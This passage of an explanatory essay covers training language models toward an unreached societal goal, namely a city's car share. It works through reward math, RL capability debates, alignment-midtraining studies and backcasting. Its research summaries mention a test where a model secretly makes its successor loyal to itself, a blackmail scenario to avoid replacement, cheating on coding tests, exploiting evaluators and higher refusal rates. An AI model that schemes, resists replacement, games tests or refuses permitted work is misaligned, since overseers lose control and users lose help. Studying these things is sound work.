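Such a model can learn very little from the city's own history about how to reach 30%. If the city once aimed for a car share of 50% and ended up at 58%, relabeling treats that period as an expert demonstration of how to reach 58%. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies the method's main weakness as never learning from the failure to reach the original goal. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the aim as reaching any "previously observed state", and this city has never observed the state it wants. Ghosh and colleagues can guarantee good results if the data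 covers every possible behavior in a predictable world, or if the learner keeps making new attempts. The city can't make thousands of attempts as a simulated robot can, because it will go through the years to 2040 only once.

The records of other cities could supply some of the missing outcomes. No published work seems to have trained a goal-conditioned model on them, and there is reason to expect trouble. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyzed a close relative of the method, which labels each recording with the total reward it earned and then asks for a high total. By Bayes' rule, the resulting model chooses action a in situation s with probability

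b(a | s) × P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s),

where b is the recorded behavior. The model keeps the old habits and gives more weight to the actions that more often preceded the requested outcome. If the outcome never occurred, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. A trained model will still output something, but the guarantees that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove get weaker as the outcome gets rarer in the data.

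The method also doesn't distinguish luck from skill. In one of their examples, slightly adapted, a safe action always pays 0.99, while a gamble pays 1 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise. A model asked for a payoff of 1 gambles every time, because only gambles have ever paid 1. Similarly, a model asked for the sharpest falls in car traffic might copy the policies of cities that happened to be in a recession.

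This kind of imitation also generally cannot combine parts of different recordings. If one city cut car trips with bus lanes and another with parking charges, but neither reached 30%, no recording shows the two measures together reaching it. Dynamic programming methods, which estimate the value of each step separately, can combine such parts.

### How far a reward can move a model

Reinforcement learning does not need a record of anyone reaching the goal, only a way to score the model's own attempts. As described earlier, developers usually subtract a penalty for leaving the original model. Let p be the old probabilities, q the new ones and r the reward. Training then tries to maximize

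(average r under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p),

where KL(q ‖ p), the average of ln(q/p) under q, measures how far q has moved from p. The best q is the formula given earlier, which in this notation is

p\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(p\*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

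β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ p\*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when q equals p\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as updating a belief, with the old model as the starting belief and the reward as new evidence. On this reading, rewarding a model resembles conditioning it, except that developers decide what counts as evidence.

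For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the result as

ln(q_a/q_b) = ln(p_a/p_b) + (r_a − r_b)/β.

Suppose the assistant recommends a car 60% of the time and the city wants 30%. The odds of recommending an alternative over a car have to rise from 0.4/0.6 to 0.7/0.3, a factor of 3.5, so the alternative needs a reward advantage of β ln 3.5, or about 1.25β. Multiplying the alternative's old weight of 0.4 by 3.5 gives 1.4, and the car's weight of 0.6 is then 30% of the total of 2.

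This advantage is modest, but its size has to be right. An advantage of 5β would cut car recommendations to 1%. With no penalty, even the smallest advantage would eliminate them, because the model would put all its probability on the best-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The 30% here refers to recommendations. Under the earlier invented response rule, which assumes that most travelers do not simply follow the assistant, recommending cars 30% of the time would lower the actual car share only to 54%.

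Habit also still determines which trips change. Suppose the assistant suggests a car for 95% of trips to the hospital and 20% of trips to the cinema. The same reward advantage of 1.25β lowers these to about 84% and 7%. The assistant still suggests a car more often for hospital trips, whether or not the original difference reflected anyone's needs. If the city wants to change hospital trips first, perhaps by adding a night bus, the reward has to depend on the type of trip.

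The rule that no reward can raise a probability of zero limits an assistant that picks from a fixed list of routes, because it can never recommend a route that is not on the list. But language models, as Li and Liu point out, give some probability to almost any sequence of words, so the practical limit is which answers a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. They call this set of answers the model's accessible support. An answer with a probability of one in a million would need a reward advantage of almost 14β to become as likely as all other answers combined, and it has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts.

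### Does reinforcement learning create new behavior?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can enable a model to find solutions it had no realistic chance of producing before, or only makes solutions already within its reach more likely. They usually test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves every problem that the trained model solves, training has only made existing successes more frequent.

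Most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared six trained models with the models they started from, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained models' successes, and all six stopped solving more questions than they newly solved, including one that gained 48 and lost 175. On a graph-coloring puzzle, training raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original model also solved every puzzle when both models had 2,048 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

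Reweighting can still achieve something that averaging cannot. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose success rate on 120 problems from a hard mathematics competition rose from 10.0% to 19.3% through reinforcement learning. They first tried sharpening the original model, which makes its likely answers even likelier, much as a low temperature does. This helped on easier problems but did not consistently help on the hard ones. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top choice of word or word fragment wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. The success rate reached 18.4%. The reward had therefore changed a small number of choices in ways that sharpening the original model could not.

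How rare a behavior can be and still increase with training depends on the reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%, while one that never produced it stayed at zero. They also trained a model on a competition problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised its success rate to 10%, but giving partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. The partial-credit reward was unusually good because they designed it for a single problem whose solution they knew. A version of the model that they had trained away from the answer learned some of the steps but never solved the problem.

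Worked examples can provide the first successes for reinforcement learning to build on. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of digits: rotating the string and adding three to its first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero. The third rose to 48%, and according to its logs, it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning. Qu then gave one of the models that had stayed at zero 100 examples of combined operations. Its success rate rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45%.

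The best evidence for new abilities comes from models that can look things up. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that the original had missed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems gained three and lost seven. These numbers are small, and 64 failed attempts are weak evidence that the original model couldn't solve a question. Zhai and colleagues also found that the model trained with reinforcement learning mostly favored strategies the original already had, and got better at using the information it found.

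*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active at the end, and presents them as evidence that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning. That may be so, but a new feature could also support behavior that the model already showed occasionally. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that this is hard to settle because, when a model was trained on a vast amount of text, researchers usually cannot tell whether a behavior was absent or just rare.

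These results conflict less than the debate suggests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that the effect of training depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. Training makes the model more reliable on tasks it already often solves. Near the edge of the model's ability, training may produce something new, usually by combining steps the model can already carry out. The length of training also matters. *What Broke & Why* limits its finding of mere reweighting to the training methods its developers ran.

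The travel assistant can easily suggest a bus, since 40% of the trips in its data already avoid the car. A journey that combines three services in a way nobody has tried is more like Qu's combined operations, and the developers would probably have to write some examples first. These conclusions extrapolate from experiments on mathematics, puzzles and search questions, none of which trained a model toward a social goal.

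### Why a proof is easier to check than a city

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had written those proofs before, so a system trained on the human record can produce work the record does not contain. The proofs also fit the pattern in the experiments, since each step follows rules mathematicians already accept and only the whole sequence is new.

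Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a program can check a finished proof line by line without knowing in advance what it should look like. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone likes it. A system can therefore make an enormous number of attempts, easily discard the failures and keep a proof that no person would have thought of.

The city can count car trips in 2040, but it can't use that count to check a suggestion the assistant makes today, because the count comes only once and years too late. The count also combines the effects of millions of suggestions with those of fuel prices, new housing and the weather, so it doesn't show which suggestions helped. The city could even reach its target of a 30% car share because poorer residents stopped making trips they used to make by car, which isn't what it voted for. Residents also have to accept how the city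 reaches the target, whereas a proof can be correct even if everyone dislikes it.

Developers would have to replace the missing check with something available sooner, such as a traffic simulation, another model's judgment or users' ratings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such substitutes, concludes that as a reward becomes less independent of the model being trained, measured gains depend more on regularities in the evaluator that the model can exploit. If a traffic simulator assumed that every bus arrived on time, the assistant could earn a high score by recommending connections that real passengers would miss.

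## Have models been trained into values that most people do not act on?

Several research groups have chosen a value that the training data mostly lacks or contradicts, trained a model to act on it, and tested the model on situations it had not seen. This is a more modest goal than aiming a model at a social target. Some groups then continued training on other material to see whether the value lasted. The travel assistant's values would also have to last through further training, because its developers would keep retraining it on new trip logs.

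### Documents about well-behaved AI

People have written a great deal about machines that deceive their makers or seize power. A model trained on such text may learn to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then behave this way itself when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment, by training several models from scratch and varying only the material about AI in the data.

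Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The researchers trained one version on ordinary text and removed most documents that mention AI from the data for another. They trained two more versions with added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the safe and honest option in one version's documents and the misaligned option in the other's.

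The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the goals its developers published or, secretly, to the model's own goals. On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing documents about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

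Those questions closely matched the added documents, with about 2,800 aligned documents for each question. In a stricter test, the researchers used 1,503 questions based on an AI safety textbook, for which they had generated no documents. Adding the aligned documents also lowered the rate of misaligned choices on these questions, from 40% to 6%, while adding the misaligned documents made no difference.

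The effect also outlasted ordinary assistant training. Tice and colleagues put every version through the same 2.15 million conversations and then through preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents late also worked. Among fully trained assistants, a model given them only in the last 1% of its text training chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one given them throughout, although the late version used about a tenth as many tokens of them. If the same held for a target state, a city could adapt an existing model instead of paying for a new one.

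However, these models only picked between written options, and their assistant training included no reinforcement learning. Training also had less to counteract than it would for the city's target of fewer cars, because the value conflicted with science fiction and safety research rather than with what people do every morning.

### Compassion for animals

Concern for animals is a closer match to a value that most people do not act on. Most people eat meat, and people have written far less about the welfare of animals than about their own. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to train this concern into Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using about 2,500 synthetic documents written like institutional reports and policy papers. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of conversations in which a user asks about an animal and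 an assistant gives a compassionate answer.

They scored both models on ANIMA, a test they had helped develop, with 26 open-ended questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and urban planning. A language model marked each answer as a pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria applied, such as whether the answer considered the animals' interests or offered cheap ways to reduce harm. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on conversations scored 40.4%.

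This gap is hard to interpret. The first model was trained on 5.12 million tokens of compassionate material and the second on 0.19 million, a 27-fold difference. The test was also small, with 26 questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran it 30 times, which makes the average more precise but does not cover more situations. They had not compared the judge's marks with those of human experts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the documents, so it may have given higher marks to phrasing like its own. When two other models wrote documents from the same templates, the resulting scores were 37.3% and 38.4%, compared with 46.7% for Gemini's. The difference is consistent with that bias, but Gemini may have written better training material, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh believe.

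The advantage of training on documents disappeared with further training. After 2,500 samples of unrelated instruction tuning, the document-trained model scored 47.9% and the conversation-trained model 41.7%. After 5,000 samples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Both models had learned from pro-animal material, so the result shows only that documents no longer worked better than conversations, not that the value had vanished.

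The effect that remained after further instruction tuning is easier to judge against a model trained without the animal-welfare documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. After the same kind of tuning, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the urban-density model 44.8%, according to their summary of the study. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion toward humans, whom its documents never mentioned. The urban-density model is the closest any of these experiments came to the case of the hypothetical city, but it served as a control for the compassion tests.

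The content of the documents limits the result further. They presented concern for animals as a way to improve efficiency and innovation but contained no instruction to care about animals, and the templates attributed invented findings to real institutions. The model may therefore have learned that compassion has practical benefits, but not to act on it when that means giving something up. It was slightly worse than the conversation-trained model at explaining trade-offs, which an assistant would need to do well in a city that wants drivers to give up some convenience. Residents could also reasonably object to an assistant trained on made-up evidence.

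### Why trained values wear off

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, have a name and a theory for this kind of erosion. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure and a small amount of data can return it almost to the behavior it had before alignment. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same thing. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so it fits the largest body of data most closely. When new data disturb the model, the fit to smaller bodies of data suffers most. Roughly, for every dataset i,

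|D_i| × ΔKL_i = the same constant,

where |D_i| is the size of the dataset and ΔKL_i is the change in the distance between the model's probabilities and that dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the data that taught a value, the same disturbance should damage the value about 1,000 times as much as it damages the older behavior.

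They tested this in two ways. First, they fine-tuned models in three steps, saving a copy after each, and trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster, then leveled off. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

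The evidence for the theory is limited. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, the derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, and the rebound experiments used examples that directly opposed the trained behavior. But the theory suggests why the value lasted better in Tice and colleagues' experiment than in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's. Tice and colleagues' documents made up about 1% of everything their model read, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh's made up less than a millionth, because Llama had already learned from trillions of tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest a different reason, that they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from a base model.

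If earlier data pulls a model away from values taught later, it may help to introduce those values earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model follow a written constitution to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained some models on these comments throughout pretraining and others on the same comments only at the end. They then tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether to report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. Among models with 3 billion parameters, those trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than those trained on them only at the end. In a smaller experiment with less data, the difference was about 4 points.

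This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents added late in training work almost as well. Their questions were closer to their documents, which may explain the difference. Minder and colleagues also found that late comments were enough to help the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

Early training did not make the values permanent. When Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, all of them made worse choices in the dilemmas, although the models with early comments still did better than the rest. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of what they had lost. Developers of the travel assistant could repeat examples of the target in every update, but nobody has tested this for a social goal. Their updates would probably weaken the assistant's earlier training more than the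 chemistry material weakened the models'. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity theory to single examples and finds that those that differ most from the aligned model's own predictions pull it most strongly toward its old behavior. A log in which 60% of trips are by car would contain many such examples for an assistant aimed at a 30% car share.

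### From professed values to actions

A model can choose the right option in a questionnaire and still act differently when it has a task to finish. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined this in a larger follow-up to Tice and colleagues' experiment. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI and another copy on 230,000 of those about misaligned AI. A third copy got neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

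On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. In more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI did at least as well as the copy trained on neither, and usually about as well as each other. The copy trained on documents about aligned AI did better in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone who plans to replace it, while the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks and has opportunities to cheat or hide what it did, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

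OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that both kinds of documents made alignment more prominent to the model, which then learned good behavior more easily from later training. It also notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. If prominence is the explanation, a city that tries to steer an assistant by adding documents about its plan might get it to bring up the car target more often without making it any more likely to recommend the bus.

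*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper split between what a model endorses and what it does. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns shipping runs to crews. The clerk can follow a charter, which favors qualified crews that have had the least work, or it can hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter favored. When the charter later favored a different crew from the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

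Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the altered model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Likewise, 2% of opposing examples lowered how often a model trained to minimize cost chose the cheapest crew, from 92% to 46%. If developers fine-tuned a travel assistant on the city's trip logs, far more than 2% of the examples would favor the car.

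Reading documents about a rule also did not reliably make models follow it. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The model followed these two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. Another model improved only from 26% to 37%. When the researchers replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, models sometimes quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew. Most conditions had only one training run, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used here.

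Other developers have had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explain the reasons for good behavior. This improved the models' conduct in agentic tests they had not trained for, and part of the improvement survived reinforcement learning. In *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) found that fine-tuning Google's Gemini 3 Flash on conversations instilled traits that held up in unfamiliar situations. A document that explains why residents chose a city with fewer cars, with examples of the advice that follows from their reasons, may therefore be more useful than one that only describes the city.

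### Rewarding the value directly

Reinforcement learning can also reward the value itself. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI with fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. People praise most of these traits more reliably than they practice them. The researchers generated conversations in which the traits are hard to maintain, each with criteria for scoring the answer. In one, a student has lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes. These conversations replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data, and a comparison model got the same amount of training without them.

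The model trained on the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In another version, the conversations were only about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these tests, which used coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%.

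As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. The choice of reward therefore made a clear difference, whereas the direction of the documents in OpenAI's earlier study mostly did not. For the city, this suggests putting more effort into scoring the assistant's advice than into describing the plan.

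Some of the improvement came from refusing more requests. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, versus 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the trained model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. Refusals are less useful in a travel assistant, since a resident who gets no answer will probably drive.

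The traits also seemed harder to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which usually makes a model's behavior worse in other areas too. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model with the beneficial traits fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Some of that difference may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits. Prompts to play a harmful role also affected the model with the traits less than the matched comparison model, while prompts to play a helpful role worked equally well on both. Such persistence would help preserve a chosen target, but it could also make the target harder to change if residents later voted to change it. The researchers warn against locking in undesirable traits.

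### From a model's conduct to a city's

All of these experiments measured what a model said or did, not whether the people who used it changed their behavior. The chatbots that shifted people's moral judgments in the experiments described earlier were following instructions to argue for a view, not acting on a trained value. Nobody has yet trained a value into a model, given the model to people and tracked what they did over the following months.

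Researchers could run a fairly cheap version of such a test with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's models. They could randomly give households a recipe assistant based on either the animal-welfare model or the urban-density model, and compare how much meat the households buy. They would have to tell participants about the possible difference, which might weaken the effect. A city could run a similar trial with two travel assistants and count actual trips.

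Even with a good result, a value would still differ from a target state. Honesty requires much the same of a model in 2026 as in 2040, and more of it is usually better. If a city's goal is a car share of 30%, an assistant should change its advice as the city gets closer and stop pushing once the city reaches the goal. The experiments trained fixed dispositions, and none trained a model to track how far a society was from its goal.

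Researchers also chose the values in every case. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the question of which values AI systems should have "requires societal deliberation and collective input", and they do not claim to have settled it.

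## How can people specify a future to aim at?

Researchers who want a model to be honest can describe honesty in a few sentences and recognize it in an answer. A city fourteen years from now is harder to describe. Nobody has lived in it, residents disagree about what it should contain, and a careless description might produce a city that has few cars, as specified, but that they dislike. Planners have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for energy, transport and food, and their main method is backcasting. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) uses a classification that sorts studies of the future by their starting question. Forecasters ask what will happen, people who write exploratory scenarios ask what could happen, and backcasters ask how to reach a particular target.

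### From energy forecasts to backcasting

In the mid-1970s, American energy agencies and companies expected demand to keep growing and planned mines and power stations to meet it. In *Energy Strategy*, Amory Lovins (1976) compared two paths the country could take over the next 50 years. One extrapolated the recent past. Most official projections on that path had energy use rising from about 75 quadrillion British thermal units a year to between 130 and 170 by 2000. The other path started from long-term goals, such as relying on renewable sources, and reached about 95.

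Lovins reached the lower figure by asking what people use energy for. They want warm rooms, light and movement, not oil or electricity for its own sake. Lovins estimated that 58% of the energy that reached American users served as heat, and that only about 8% went to uses, other than low-temperature heating and cooling, that needed electricity. Many of the planned power stations would therefore have supplied high-grade energy for jobs that did not need it. The same question is useful for the hypothetical city, whose residents want to get to work and to the doctor but may not care much about driving.

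Lovins objected that some of the 1972 forecasts had ignored both conservation and the effect of prices on demand, which better forecasting could fix. He also objected that money and political effort spent on the first path could close off the second. A country that builds for the forecast demand makes that demand more likely, much as the travel assistant makes driving more likely when it suggests cars because people drive.

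The Canadian researcher John Robinson named backcasting in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposes setting policy goals first and then working out how to meet them. Quist recounts in *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007) that Robinson meant to show policymakers how feasible different energy futures were and what each would involve, not to produce blueprints. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) extended the method to environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. Planners could also work backward from a future they wanted to avoid.

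In these early versions of backcasting, analysts took the goals from outside the study. The argument for the method in 1982 was that it was a better way to inform a government's choice. By 2003, Robinson wanted residents to construct futures themselves, see the likely consequences and change their minds, so that backcasting would also help them find out what they wanted.

In 1996, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg set out when planners should prefer backcasting to forecasting. Quist lists his conditions: the problem is complex and persistent, it calls for major change, dominant trends are part of it, markets do not deal with its side effects, and there is enough time to develop real alternatives. Dreborg also thought people's sense of what is reasonable could block change, so a good backcast should describe options they had not considered. The city meets Dreborg's conditions fairly well.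 Its roads and parking encourage driving, drivers do not pay for the noise, and it has until 2040.

In 2000, two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, added that planners should first forecast where present trends lead, and backcast only if the forecast misses the target. If cheap electric bikes were already bringing the city's car share down to 28%, ordinary planning would be enough. Kishita and colleagues make this condition part of their definition, using "backcasting" only for goals that require structural change.

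### The five steps of a participatory backcast

In the early 1990s, Dutch researchers began to involve companies, public interest groups and others in the process. Quist and Philip Vergragt compared the methods that followed and in 2006 proposed a common five-step framework.

The participants first agree on the problem, its boundaries and the assumptions they will not reopen. Sometimes a sponsor settles these beforehand. The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme set a horizon of 40 years and a target of a twentyfold environmental improvement, and got ministries and leading firms to approve both before individual projects began. In the city, people would decide at this stage whether the target covers commuters from outside and whether delivery vans count.

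In the second step, they describe the future they want. In the third, they look back from it and ask what must have changed along the way. In a later version of this step, Quist asks what has to change, how, and who would have to do it. The third step gives the method its name, but planners have developed it least. Of the four approaches that Quist compared, two had a separate step for looking back, and neither prescribed a tool for it.

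The fourth step is to fill in the details and turn them into an agenda for the next few years. Researchers on the European SusHouse project, which planned sustainable households for 2040, scored their scenarios at this stage for environmental gain, consumer acceptance and economic credibility. In the last step, the organizers try to get ministries, firms or other bodies to adopt the agenda. Participants can return to earlier steps at any time, and a poor score in the fourth step is a good reason to redo the second.

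Quist also separates three kinds of demands that organizers can place on an exercise. Normative demands concern what the future must achieve, process demands concern how people take part, and knowledge demands concern the quality of the evidence. An exercise can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a fair and lively workshop may still produce a transport plan with too few bus seats for the passengers it assumes.

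### A number, a set of limits or an ordinary day

The simplest target is a number with a date. Kishita and colleagues describe a Swedish study that started from the target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from Swedes' transport by 63% between 2018 and 2035. The study counted emissions over the whole life cycle and attributed them to consumers, so its target differed from a 63% cut in exhaust emissions within Sweden.

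A numerical target fixes one quantity and leaves everything else open. Its great advantage is that supporters and opponents can both check it, but it is easy to choose a number that does not match the wish behind it. Suppose the city's residents make a million trips a day, 600,000 of them by car. If the population grows and trips increase by 20%, a car share of 30% means 360,000 car trips, a cut of 40% rather than 50%. Distance matters too. If half of today's car trips are 2 kilometers long and half are 10, replacing all the short ones would halve the number of car trips but remove only a sixth of the kilometers driven. A city that wanted quieter main roads could therefore meet its target without making them much quieter.

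Planners can instead set limits that any acceptable future must respect. In *Backcasting*, Holmberg and Robert (2000) recommend the method for complex problems that present trends help cause. They start from general principles of sustainability rather than a picture of one future. Quist summarizes these principles as using fewer resources, reducing emissions, protecting biodiversity and ecosystems, and using resources fairly and efficiently. Companies including Ikea and the carpet maker Interface have used this approach, with employees suggesting how their company could meet the principles.

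If x stands for the complete condition of the city, a set of limits can be written as

g₁(x) ≤ c₁, g₂(x) ≤ c₂, …, g_m(x) ≤ c_m,

where each g is something measurable and each c is the most that people will accept. The city might limit the noise outside homes, the number of road deaths and the time it takes to reach a hospital without a car. Any future that satisfies every limit counts as acceptable, whether it relies on trams, bicycles or shorter journeys. This suits people who disagree about trams but agree about noise.

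A set of limits can fail because someone left one out. Without a limit on isolation, the city could satisfy the other three by keeping old people at home. Limits can also conflict so that no future satisfies them all, and people may discover this only after years of work. A principle such as fairness needs a measure and a threshold before anyone can test a plan against it, and people who agreed on the principle may disagree about the threshold.

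The third form is a story about daily life. Kishita and colleagues report working with officials and residents of a Japanese municipality on a future with 75% lower carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. They wrote it as illustrated storylines, showed these to households and collected their comments. A story for the other city might follow a nurse who finishes a late shift in 2040, waits six minutes for a bus and walks the last 300 meters along a lit street. The story specifies details that a car share leaves out, such as the wait, the walk and whether she feels safe, but not how many residents live like this or what the buses cost.

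Details make a story easier to believe, but each one is another thing that has to come true. If a story has ten independent details, each with a 90% chance of being achievable, the chance that all ten are achievable is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A story also tends to resemble its writer's life, so a planner who works office hours might never think of the night bus.

The three forms have different weaknesses, so the city would benefit from using all of them. It could track progress by the car share and use limits to rule out ways of reaching 30% that nobody wanted. Stories would be most useful for finding missing limits. For instance, the story of the nurse's walk home suggests adding one for street safety.

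### Letting stories and models correct each other

Residents seldom arrive at a meeting with a story like this. The writer Robert Jungk and his colleagues developed future workshops to help people without planning experience produce one. A workshop has three main phases. In the first, participants collect complaints about the present, such as "I can't let my son cycle to school." In the second, they turn the complaints into wishes and imagine a future that fulfills them, and the facilitator does not allow objections about cost or feasibility. The group considers those objections in the third phase, when it looks for ways to achieve the parts it likes best.

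The ban on objections lets people discuss what they want before they argue about how to get it. In an ordinary meeting, somebody proposes a tram, somebody else says the city cannot afford one, and the group spends the evening on trams without having discussed what it wanted from them. However, the third phase relies on what the people in the room happen to know, and they may not notice that two popular wishes need the same strip of road.

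Environmental researchers use the story-and-simulation method to find inconsistencies in imagined futures. A group writes stories about the future, and modelers translate each story into numbers and use a computer model to calculate the consequences. Where the story and the results conflict, the group revises one of them and repeats the cycle until the two are consistent. Kok et al. (2011) combined stakeholder scenarios with backcasting to study the future of Europe's fresh water.

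Either the story or the model may need correcting. Suppose the city's story has everyone taking the tram to a new hospital, and the model shows 9,000 passengers an hour on a line with room for 6,000. The group has to change the story, perhaps by adding a second line or moving some clinics closer to where people live. In another round, the model might predict that hardly anyone will cycle, because its developers estimated willingness to cycle from surveys taken where the roads were dangerous. The residents would be right to reject that result, since their story is about a city with safe roads.

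The second case matters for any target that breaks with the past. The behavioral parts of a model come from records of past behavior, so a traffic model can pull a plan back toward present habits, just as a language model trained on trip logs can. The number of seats on a tram and the width of a street do not depend on habits. Modelers can therefore hold a story firmly to physical and financial limits, but should treat predictions about what people will be willing to do as open to argument.

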